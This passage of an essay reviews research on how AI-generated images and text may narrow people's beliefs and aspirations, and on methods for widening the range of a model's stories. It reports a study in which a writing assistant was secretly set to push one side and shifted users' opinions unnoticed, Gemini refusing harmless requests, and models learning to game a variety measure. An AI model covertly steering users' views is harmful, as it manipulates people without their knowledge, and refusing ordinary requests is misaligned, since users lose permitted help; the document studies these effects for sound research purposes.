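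Generated material can also narrow culture without any retraining. In *'Visual elevator music'*, a commentary on the loop experiment, Elgammal (2026) points out that people already turn pictures into summaries and summaries into pictures, and often choose from options that AI has produced. Elgammal concludes that cultural stagnation is "already happening", but the loop experiment doesn't establish this, because nobody in it could reject a dull picture or ask for something else.

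Charity appeals show how the process might work outside the laboratory. Suppose a charity needs a picture for a campaign about hunger and doesn't want to photograph a real child in distress. It asks a generator for "a hungry child in Africa" and gets a barefoot child in front of a mud hut. The charity publishes the picture, and someone uploads a similar one to a stock library with the caption "African village". A newspaper buys that one for an unrelated article, and a developer later collects the picture and its caption as training data. Each person has made an understandable choice, and the charity may even have protected a child's privacy, but the next generator's training data now includes one more picture that links Africa with hunger.

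Many such pictures in a stock library would show that generated images are in circulation, but not that they had narrowed the range of images, since charities and photographers were using similar ones long before AI. A researcher would need to compare the library's pictures of African villages from before and after it accepted generated ones, and check whether buyers' choices had also changed. To show an effect on later models, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the generated pictures and one without, then ask both for a picture of an African village.

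## Testing whether readers and writers are affected

An audit can show that an image generator keeps producing pictures of hungry African children. To find out whether newspaper readers come to believe that most African children are hungry, researchers also have to study the readers.

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that most describe what a system produces or how people behave towards a group, and leave out changes in what people think. Such definitions tend to imply that anyone who often sees a negative association will accept it as true, which ignores people's experience and ability to think critically. Skewed output may also reflect an inequality without adding to it. Chien and Danks propose defining the harm by changes in what people believe, feel, notice or consider, and treating behaviour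 as evidence of those changes. This definition suits aspirational harm, which depends on what people can imagine.

One of the harms Chien and Danks list is a "reduction in options considered". To illustrate it, they asked ChatGPT to name some famous football stars, and it listed only men, including Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. A girl who reads the list might lose interest in playing, or she might have watched women's football all her life and think the list silly. Chien and Danks treat the effect as a question about the user, which can't be answered from the list alone.

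They recommend adapting questionnaires that psychologists have already tested. To measure a reduction in options, they suggest one questionnaire about regret over a decision and another about enjoyment of life. Neither seems suitable, because a woman who never thought of playing football has no decision to regret and may be content. More usefully, they advise researchers to ask people the same questions before and after they use a system, and say this may mean following them for years or even decades. They also point out that an effect too small to matter to one person can matter to a group. For example, if a chatbot lowered girls' chance of applying for an engineering course from 10% to 9%, no girl would notice, but among 100,000 girls, 1,000 fewer would apply.

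### Who looks like a financial manager

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot tested whether AI pictures change beliefs about who does a job. When they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. They then recruited 100 people, who looked at sets of six faces and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. Each set had a man and a woman from each of three groups: White, Asian and Black. After 100 choices, some participants saw the AI pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, while a comparison group saw abstract patterns. Everyone then made another 100 choices.

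The people who saw the AI pictures chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing them and 38% afterwards. In the comparison group, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The two changes differ by about seven percentage points, though the true difference could plausibly be from one to 13. Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), was 0.46. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the AI pictures would shift further towards White men than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 63% of the time.

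A follow-up experiment produced similar results, so the effect is probably real, but it may not be a lasting change of belief. Glickman and Sharot had told participants that the pictures were AI images of financial managers, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Participants also made their second round of choices straight after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts. Participants still chose someone other than the White man most of the time, so they did not simply adopt the pattern in the generator's images.

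Another of their experiments suggests that people can learn a bias instead of just copying it. They showed 120 people a cloud of moving dots and asked what percentage was moving to the right. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's, so they could not copy its answer. When the algorithm exaggerated the rightward movement by about 25 percentage points, their estimates gradually rose by about two points. When the algorithm was accurate, their estimates became more accurate. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. Assessors therefore can't tell whether a system has affected people just by asking them.

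People also seem to give more weight to an AI's judgment than to another person's, at least in some tasks. When participants in Glickman and Sharot's study judged whether a group of faces looked sad or happy overall, they changed their answer 33% of the time if an AI disagreed, compared with 11% if another participant did. They also picked up less of the AI's bias when they were told it was a person. This is some evidence for Fazelpour and Magnani's view that AI should be scrutinized separately from older media, though judging the mood of a crowd is very different from choosing a career.

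### Pictures, words and three days

Pictures may affect beliefs more than text does. Guilbeault and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, randomly assigned 423 Americans to search Google for pictures of jobs in science, technology and the arts, for news text about those jobs, or for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each job with women or men, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

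On average, the associations were 0.06 stronger among people who had searched for pictures than in either of the other groups, while reading news text made no detectable difference. Some effects were larger than this average. People who had read about models rated the job −0.32, while those who had looked at pictures of them rated it −0.62. The pictures were ordinary search results, not AI-generated, but a generated picture of a person also has to show some apparent gender, which a sentence can leave open.

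Participants chose which pictures to upload, so someone who already thought of engineers as men could have picked a man. This weakens the finding that people's beliefs about a job closely matched the pictures they had uploaded, because the beliefs could have come first. It doesn't affect the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

Guilbeault and colleagues also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts than the reverse. They repeated the test three days later, the longest follow-up in any of the experiments described here. Only the people who had searched for pictures still had significantly stronger associations than the control group. But psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is, and even on the first day the picture group's scores were not clearly higher than the text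 group's. The researchers call these results suggestive.

In a later project, Guilbeault and two other researchers ran a similar experiment about age with 459 people. On average, participants who uploaded a picture of a woman for a job guessed that its workers were 1.75 years younger than the control group guessed, while those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed that they were 0.64 years older. The project also examined ChatGPT. According to Nature Asia (2025), the model wrote 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, and then rated older men's applications more highly. Nobody tested whether employers who read such CVs changed their minds, and the experiment with people used pictures from a search engine, so the two findings don't show that ChatGPT teaches employers to prefer older men.

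### Following advice about a stranger

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of stereotyped advice in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked words from a list to describe each one's character. They then did the same for new faces, with suggestions that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from an AI. Some participants got words that fitted gender stereotypes, and others got words that contradicted them.

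Even without advice, people tended to choose stereotypically male words for men and female words for women. Stereotyped suggestions made this tendency stronger, and the opposite suggestions reversed it. In the second experiment, with 191 people, participants took up 46% of the bias in the stereotyped suggestions but only 29% of the bias in the opposite ones. The difference arose because people were more reluctant to accept female words than male words for men, while they accepted both equally readily for women. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of campaigning have challenged stereotypes of women much more than stereotypes of men.

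In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 turned the chosen words into short character descriptions. The results were similar, but the descriptions made advice that contradicted stereotypes more persuasive than single words had. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a system, although the results also suggest that a story against a stereotype doesn't fully cancel out a story that supports one.

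These experiments measured what people chose while the advice was on the screen. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger except his face may reasonably follow advice from a system that claims to have analysed it, and then forget the advice. To show that the advice had changed people's beliefs, Allan and colleagues would have had to show them another set of faces afterwards without advice.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

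Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested how an opinionated writing assistant affects the people who use it. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good when helping one group and that it is bad when helping another.

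Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The fastest writers showed the largest effect, so some people probably accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

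Afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The shift in opinion had an effect size (d) of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen user of an assistant would lean further towards its view than a randomly chosen unaided writer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The change is small, but it followed a task that took about six minutes.

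Most users did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because stating an opinion first might have made people feel committed to it. They found that the assistant had influenced these recollections too. A school that wants to know whether a chatbot has changed its pupils' plans should ask about those plans before the pupils start using it, because their later memories may be unreliable.

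Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant in this experiment a strong slant. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86% supported the intended side, probably a higher share than an ordinary assistant would produce by accident. The researchers also chose a subject on which few people have fixed views.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues have since tested more divisive subjects, including the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised testing in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the assistant shifted opinions across the subjects and among people of all political leanings. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither prevented the shift. A notice under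 a chat window saying that the AI may be biased is therefore unlikely to prevent it either.

The biased suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. If new information were the main influence, reading a complete argument should work at least as well. A better explanation may be that people work out what they think partly from what they have just written, one of the possibilities Jakesch and colleagues discuss. In their experiment, the assistant affected people's writing from the first sentence, and its influence didn't build up in the way one would expect if it were slowly convincing them.

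If this explanation is right, a teenager who writes a personal statement with a chatbot might be more affected by its ideas than one who only reads its advice. The experiments make this plausible, but they measured opinions about public policy. A person's view on standardised testing may be much easier to change than her view of what kind of person she is.

### What happens to people's own writing

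An assistant can also make different people's writing more alike without giving them an opinion. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had Indian and American participants write about cultural subjects, with and without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, the Indian writers' style moved towards the Americans', and they saved less time than the Americans did. The harm therefore fell more heavily on the Indian writers, which matters for claims of injustice.

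Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some with access to story ideas from an AI and others without. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and better written, and the less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more similar to one another, even though each writer had a good reason to accept the help.

Models write similar stories by themselves, which could partly explain this, since writers who draw on the same narrow range of ideas tend to produce similar stories. But neither experiment shows that the writers' imaginations had narrowed. A participant might accept a suggestion about a festival and still have plenty of ideas of her own. To test whether they had, researchers would have to ask the same people to write another story without help some weeks later.

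Readers may also misjudge the writer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) therefore studies distortion as a difference in how readers see writers and their opinions, not just a change in wording. Audits of text would miss this harm. For example, if an assistant makes an Indian applicant's essay sound like everyone else's, an admissions officer might conclude that she has nothing particular to say, even though her ideas haven't changed.

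### When AI adds a possibility

AI can also suggest possibilities that people hadn't considered. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each undecided between two options, such as law school and medical school. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way. The others spent seven to ten minutes talking to animated versions of themselves, aged by 30 years and speaking in a copy of their own voice. These older selves described how life had gone after one of the choices.

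Some participants met three of these characters, one for each of their own options and one for a third option that the AI had worked out from their goals and values. For someone torn between medicine and engineering who also loved teaching, the AI might suggest becoming a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the 40 people in this group chose the new option. In the control group, where people had to think of a third option themselves, only one of 37 chose one.

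This is direct evidence that AI can widen the choices people consider, though it comes from very few people. The elaborate characters may not have been necessary. A friend who asked "Have you thought about teaching?" might have had the same effect, and the experiment had no group that simply received the suggestion in writing. Changes in people's sense of control over their lives, and in how conflicted they felt, did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who changed their minds were also less committed to acting on their decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured these outcomes immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether any of the eight took a step towards the new career.

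The same technology may narrow people's choices if it shows them only one future. About 18% of the people who met only the character for their first option switched to that option, compared with 8% of the control group. For the second option, the figures were 15% and 5%. With groups of fewer than 40, differences of this size could be due to chance, though they are in the expected direction. The researchers designed every character to show how its choice could turn out well. Such a character can make a career vivid without giving a realistic idea of how people get into it or why some give up.

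For people with few other sources of guidance, knowing how to reach a goal may be the greater need. *Hope, Aspirations, and the Impact of LLMs on Female Programming Learners* (Behmanush, Akhtari and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 136 women in Afghanistan who were studying programming online while restrictions kept women out of much formal education and work. The survey adapted the Hope Scale, a psychological questionnaire. Four of its statements measure determination to reach a goal, and four others measure whether a person can see ways of getting there, which the researchers call "avenues". Each set is scored from 4 to 20.

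The 73 women with access to language models averaged 16.9 for avenues, compared with 16.3 for the 63 women without access. If access made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time. The two groups did not clearly differ in determination or total score. Access wasn't random, so the women who had it may also have had better internet connections, more money or more supportive families. All the women had already started learning to program despite the restrictions, so the survey is weak evidence about women who never considered it.

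The questionnaire may be more useful than the comparison. Women's answers to its different statements were reasonably consistent, and most of those the researchers asked found the statements easy to understand. It also separates wanting something from seeing a way to it, the distinction Appadurai thinks matters most. But it can't measure narrowing by itself, because a woman who has only ever considered one career may know several good ways into it and get a high score.

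### A study of the link nobody has tested

Researchers have tested whether brief exposure to pictures changes beliefs, and whether AI assistance changes what people write and the opinions they report soon afterwards. None of these studies tested whether months of narrow stories or advice change what people imagine for themselves, and combining their results can't answer that question. A small shift in beliefs about financial managers might fade by the next day or grow with every picture, but in either case we wouldn't know whether a particular girl still thinks of finance as a job for her. The experiments also recruited adults, while Glickman and Sharot suspect that children would adopt an AI's biases more readily.

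Schools' careers chatbots would be a practical way to test this. Researchers could recruit classes of 14-year-olds in many schools and assign each class by lot to one of three groups for a year:

| Group | What pupils use | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | The careers chatbot that the school already has | The starting point for both comparisons |
| Wider chatbot | The same chatbot, adjusted to describe more kinds of career and several routes into each, in answers of the same length | Whether the range of the advice matters |
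| Usual advice | Careers lessons and advisers, with no school chatbot | Whether the ordinary chatbot leaves pupils better or worse off |

The researchers would assign whole classes because a girl using the ordinary chatbot could easily hear about the wider one's suggestions from classmates. Before starting, they would need to audit the ordinary chatbot to confirm that it offers girls a narrower range than boys. If it doesn't, the study can't test the effect of narrow advice. The researchers would not deliberately make any pupil's advice worse, since the schools already use the ordinary version.

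The main measure should be what pupils think of without prompting. Each pupil would have ten minutes to list every career she could imagine having, then mark the ones she expects to have a real chance at and write down her next step towards each. Raters who don't know which group she was in would count the different kinds of career, so that five sorts of nursing wouldn't count as five. They would also check the list for local opportunities the researchers chose in advance, such as engineering apprenticeships, and a careers adviser would judge whether the next steps were realistic. The adapted Hope Scale and a question about pupils' beliefs, such as whether women can be engineers, could supplement this.

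The chatbots could also mention a few jobs that pupils have never heard of. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* tested 130 Americans in a similar way, using trades such as peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gem-cutter). For each trade, participants saw image search results with either nine men to every woman or equal numbers of men and women. People have few prior ideas about who does such jobs, so the effect of the pictures is easier to see.

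Pupils would complete the exercise before using any of the systems, again after one term, and again at the end of the year. The researchers would then repeat it every year until the pupils were 18, and record which courses and apprenticeships they applied for. If a difference disappeared once pupils stopped using the chatbot, its suggestions had probably only been fresh in their minds. The applications would show whether a change in what pupils imagined had any practical effect.

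The study would have to be large. To compare girls in two groups, the approximate number needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the effect were as small as the change of opinion Jakesch and colleagues found (d of about 0.2), each group would need 392 girls. Girls in the same class tend to have similar ideas, so each extra classmate adds less information. With 12 girls in a class and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.05, or 1.55. Each group would then need about 608 girls, or 51 classes, making about 153 classes in total before allowing for pupils who leave. Checking whether girls lose more than boys could take up to twice as many. An education ministry or a large chatbot supplier could run a study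 of this size, but a single school could not.

The evidence of aspirational harm would be strongest if girls with the ordinary chatbot thought of fewer of the chosen opportunities than girls with the usual advice, and if this gap lasted and was smaller among boys with similar marks. If girls with the ordinary chatbot did worse only than girls with the wider chatbot, the school would be missing a chance to help them but wouldn't have left them worse off than before. Similar results across all three groups in a study this large would be a good reason to doubt that the range of a careers chatbot's advice has much effect.

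Many pupils in the usual-advice group would ask a chatbot at home about careers, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect. The researchers should record this use but still compare the groups as they were assigned, because pupils who seek out a chatbot probably differ from those who don't. Even a perfect study could test only the advice pupils get directly. If AI has also changed the films, advertisements and novels that reach all the pupils, comparing the groups won't reveal the effect, because every group will have had the same exposure.

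## Getting a wider range of stories from a model

The trial in schools would need a careers chatbot that describes more kinds of career than the ordinary one, and a developer could try to build it in several ways. Changing a setting takes no extra work and rewording the request takes very little, while retraining a model can require hundreds of thousands of human judgements. It makes sense to start with the easiest remedies, so long as somebody checks that the chatbot tells a wider range of stories and doesn't just word the same ones differently.

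### Turning up the temperature

Raising the temperature makes unlikely word fragments more likely, so it should make rare stories more likely too. Thennal and Hatzel tested this with their three-story comparison on three versions of a small Olmo model. The first had only learned to imitate example answers, while the other two had also gone through preference tuning. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the first version's self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, but self-similarity in the other two barely changed. Even at 1.0, the first version's stories were rarely more similar to a person's story than to another model's. Changing top-p made no consistent difference.

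The automatic judge they used here agreed with people only 77% of the time, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. They also didn't try temperatures above 1.0, but higher temperatures don't look promising. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the variety of a model's stories after discarding any that fell clearly below its usual quality. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the score was 5.25 at a temperature of 1, at most 3.07 at 3, and at most 0.31 at 5, presumably because hardly any acceptable stories were left.

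Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, offer an explanation based on 14 models. Good and bad continuations are mixed far down a model's ranking of what could come next. A higher temperature takes probability away from the few most likely continuations, but much of it goes to nonsense. A cutoff strict enough to exclude the nonsense also excludes many good continuations, and these losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cutoff kept 90% of the good options at each of 20 points in a story, only about 12% of the good stories would still be possible.

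Sometimes a model's most likely answer is so far ahead of the others that no available temperature setting makes much difference. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. In some of their tests, the most likely answer led the second most likely by about 14 in natural log-probability. Temperature divides that lead, and a 70:30 split needs a lead of only ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The temperature would therefore have to be 14/0.85, or about 16.5, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

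Raising a model's temperature can fail obviously, by producing gibberish, or less noticeably, by rewording a story while keeping its plot. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) cites a finding by Tevet and Berant that such settings can change a text's form without much changing its meaning.

### Telling the model what to avoid

Users who are tired of the same story often ask for a different one, which researchers call negative prompting. Thennal and Hatzel tried a demanding version in which models took turns writing. Each model received all the earlier stories for the prompt, including those by other models, and was told to make the next one as different as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but most still wrote stories that were more like their own than like other models', and their stories remained much closer to other models' stories than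 to people's.

A simpler test by Jang and colleagues suggests why. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of them. Ruling out the most common answer had mostly made another answer common. Similarly, a developer who tells a model not to make gay characters quarrel with an aunt may get many stories in which they quarrel with a brother-in-law. The auditor should therefore check both that the aunt has gone and how often the new most common plot appears.

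### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the request instead of the settings. The model is told to write five answers, as if drawing them at random from everything it might say, and to state a probability for each. In a stronger version, it is told to give only answers with a probability below 0.10. If the user wants one story, the software can then pick one of the five.

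Tuning sharpens a model's preferences, so it may have made one story the favourite response to "write a story", but the favourite response to a request for a range of stories should itself be a range. Jang and colleagues' number and letter tests strongly support this. They measured how much probability the answers put in the wrong place, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Eight ways of asking for one answer at a time gave average errors of at least 0.43, even when the prompt explained the problem or included examples. Asking for a list of answers, or for the probabilities themselves, cut the error to 0.03.

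Stories also improve. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method, asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye,". In all three of the ordinary stories they print, a woman called Elara has vanished from the bed she shares with Liam. With verbalized sampling, a childhood friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe goes out, and a DJ collapses behind his turntables. Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

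| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain in variety. In a separate test on poems, preference tuning had cut a model's variety score from 45.4% to 10.8%, and verbalized sampling raised it to about 30%. According to the AI judge that scored the writing, the method lowered quality somewhat in smaller models and less in larger ones.

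Geng and colleagues later found that a plain list often beat verbalized sampling. They suggest this is because they had tuned the length of the lists and asked for up to 512 answers to a request, while earlier tests had asked for 8 to 32. If they are right, the benefit comes mostly from having the model write several answers in one response, and the stated probabilities add little. Lists work less well for long stories, because only a few fit into one response. Using several models doesn't help much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose the best of 18 open models for each request. This raised their combined score for variety and quality from 23.8% to 26.3%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 33.0%.

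Verbalized sampling aims to recover the range of stories that the model had before tuning, so it can reproduce a narrow range of stories about a particular group. If 60% of the holiday stories the model originally learned about gay men were about quarrels, a faithful sample will have the same share. Asking for unlikely answers widens the range further, but a story can be unlikely because it is absurd. The method can also fail by producing superficial variety, such as five stories set in different places that all contain a family argument. These experiments measured overall variety and didn't compare stories across groups, so a developer can't assume that every group benefits equally.

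### Rolling dice over the plot

*Gacha Decoding* takes the random choice away from the model altogether. The name comes from Japanese vending machines that dispense a random toy, and the method has four steps:

1. The model names the decisions that will shape the story, such as its setting, main character and ending.
2. For the first decision, it lists several clearly different options.
3. A random number generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision in the light of that choice.
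4. When every decision has an answer, the model writes the story.

Setting a story in ancient Rome brings up gladiators and conspiracies in the senate, which might never have appeared in a list of complete stories. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with each decision.

Geng and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to see which mattered. With Claude Opus 4.8, the full method scored 10.08 for variety in creative writing. Listing complete plans and picking one at random scored 8.20. When the model chose from its own options without the dice, the score fell to 6.75. In ordinary chat, the same change roughly halved the variety score, because the model kept choosing from the middle of its lists. A person who always picks the most familiar of five options could undo the benefit in the same way.

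The method also works on prompt expansion, the step that put headscarves on the Iranian schoolgirls. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the expanded requests, the variety of the finished pictures rose from 4.01 to 9.23. In principle, the method could treat what the girls wear in 2040 as one of the decisions. But a random draw can only pick from the options the model lists, so if they are five styles of headscarf, every girl will wear one. Equal odds can also mislead, since a far-fetched option in a list of five will appear in a fifth of the pictures. People can read the lists, though, and a missing option is easier to spot there than in a thousand finished stories.

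### Training for variety

Training is an expensive remedy, but it may be the only one that helps people who use a model in the ordinary way. Diverse Preference Optimization, a version of preference tuning that Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, samples several answers to each request and trains the model to prefer a good, rare answer to a poor, common one. They reported that stories became 74.6% more diverse, with about the same quality.

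Two methods try to let developers get varied answers from a model on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) attaches explicit labels during training, so that each label leads to a different kind of answer, and tests the model's abilities and its variety together. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a similar control keeps a model's solutions varied during later training on mathematics and code. Rewarding rare stories without also rewarding bad ones is harder, because a program cannot check a story the way it can check those solutions.

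*Sample What You Say* (2026) aims instead to train models to follow a stated distribution, and argues that restoring diversity is no substitute for this. The difference matters when models portray people. A developer might want stories about nurses to include men about as often as real wards do, and a model that produced more varied nurses could still include far too many or too few men.

Whichever method a developer uses, the model may learn to vary only what the training measures. If the measure rewards new words, the model can score well by retelling the same plot with new names and settings. A large gain on the training measure, but little or none on a measure not used in training, such as the three-story comparison, would be a sign of this.

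### Training for several communities

Even varied answers may not include what a particular community wants. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers that the researchers had selected because they expressed secular or traditional values, or stressed self-expression or security. People in every country disagreed widely. Nearly all of the 21 models in the study, writing in English, leaned towards secular answers and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

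Preference tuning can't easily correct this, because raters can choose only from the answers in front of them. Some people who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would like an answer that speaks to their faith, and others would prefer one that doesn't. If all the candidate answers are secular, raters who want a religious one can't express that preference. Sets of four ordinary answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time.

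The researchers raised those figures to 60% and 53% with a simple prompt, asking a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". All four methods they tested for adapting a model then did better at learning each set of values. Contrasting answers from one model also worked much better than ordinary answers from all 21. The researchers then collected 233,319 comparisons in this way from people in the five countries and made them public.

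If every candidate story about a gay man's holiday contains a quarrel, no rater can reward one about a skiing trip without a quarrel, however many gay men are among the raters. Two broad scales of values also leave out a great deal, and a national sample mostly reflects the majority. A model tuned to what most people in a country like may give its minorities the stories the majority likes to hear about them. An auditor would then see differences between countries grow while each country's stories about its own minorities stayed as narrow as before.

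### Adding identities to pictures

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a more direct approach for its image generator, DALL-E 2. It said that when a request described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter", the images would now better reflect the diversity of the world's population. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Users soon found that when they asked for a person holding a sign but didn't say what was on it, the sign sometimes read "black" or "female", which suggested that the system was adding such words to their requests.

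This took little effort and dealt with a real fault, since a generator that draws only white male firefighters misleads people about who can be one. But the rule can fail when a request implies race without stating it. In February 2024, people asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. On 22 February, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, wrote that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August, starting with paying users.

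Even a perfect rule of this kind would determine only who appears in the picture. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing who appears can leave stereotypes in place. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the opening of a story about someone in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

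Yet the order of the occupations still followed gender stereotypes. The researchers ranked occupations from most female to most male in each model's stories, and compared the ranking with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. Depending on the model, roughly 73% to 87% of pairs of jobs came in the same order in both. The models' rankings were closer to these stereotypes than to the gender makeup of the American workforce. So a model can replace many of its male lawyers with women and still be more likely to make a lawyer a man than a nurse.

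Chen and colleagues suspect that tuning produced the surplus of women, because GPT-2 XL, an old model without such tuning, wrote 82% of its stories with a male lead. The comparison is weak because the models differ in many other ways, including their size and training text. The study also recorded only the characters' names and jobs, so it doesn't show whether the women were in charge or whether their stories all followed the same course. If a careers tool adds more women scientists but makes them all tough, it changes who appears and still offers only one model of female success. Developers therefore have to measure separately who appears, what power they have and what happens to them.

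### What more variety can cost

A wider range of answers doesn't help when the user needs one right answer. In Dhingra's example, someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A good answer mentions several kinds of treatment, but the facts about drug interactions and safe doses should be the same every time. For simple questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state", verbalized sampling widened the range with almost no loss of accuracy. A story set in a real laboratory in 1943 is harder because the plot can vary freely, but some facts about who worked there must stay the same.

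More varied answers can also be worse. In the study of 18 models by Liu, Xu and colleagues, the model with the best overall score gave about 43 different answers out of 50, compared with 28 from a model picked at random, but its answers averaged 3.0 for quality against 3.7. A novelist looking for ideas would probably accept lower quality for more variety, but a parent who wants one good bedtime story might not.

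Someone who requests a story about a gay man's painful Christmas with his family should get one, and a system that replaced it with a skiing trip would be meddling. The remedy should apply only to the parts of the story that the request leaves open, so it can do less for users who ask for a stereotype in detail.

Personalisation looks like a way round these conflicts, since each person could get the stories that suit them. Dhingra notes that it calls for variety between users but consistency for each one, and that too much of it can trap people in a filter bubble, where they see only more of what they already like. The standard measure of variety makes the problem clear. If pᵢ is the share of stories of kind i, the variety in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and for any set of users who get equal numbers of stories:

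H(all stories) = average H(one user's stories) + difference between users

The last term is a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence for more than two groups. Suppose that four users all get the same even mixture of stories about family quarrels and stories about skiing trips. The variety is 1 bit for each user and 1 bit overall. The system then learns their tastes and gives one user only quarrels, another only skiing, a third only ghost stories and the fourth only romances. Overall variety doubles to 2 bits, while each user's falls to zero.

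A company that measured only the total variety of stories across all users could report a success even if each user got a narrow range. The restriction could be worse if the system inferred that a user was gay and therefore gave them more stories about being gay. An auditor therefore needs to follow simulated users through many requests and measure the variety that each one gets. A narrow range is a concern when users never chose it or can't tell that it exists. A user who has asked only for ghost stories may be happy with them.

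### A test before release

A developer who makes any of these changes should decide what counts as success before seeing the results, and compare answers to the same requests from before and after the change. The figures below are invented. They describe a tool that writes stories for schools, which was given the request "Write a short story about a scientist" 400 times before and 400 times after its developer added an instruction to include more women and put them in charge more often. Two people who didn't know which version had produced each story recorded who the scientist was, whether the scientist ran the laboratory, and the main plot.

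| Invented results | Women, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 80 | 200 | 200 |
| Runs the laboratory | 20 (25%) | 120 (60%) | 124 (62%) |
| Plot: wins over people who doubted them | 48 (60%) | 130 (65%) | 30 (15%) |
| Plot: chooses between work and family | 16 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) |
| Plot: makes a discovery by accident | 8 (10%) | 12 (6%) | 50 (25%) |
| Plot: falls out with a rival | 4 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 46 (23%) |
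| Plot: has to put right a mistake | 2 (2.5%) | 4 (2%) | 40 (20%) |
| Plot: something else | 2 (2.5%) | 4 (2%) | 24 (12%) |
| Chance that two stories share a plot | 41% | 47% | 19% |

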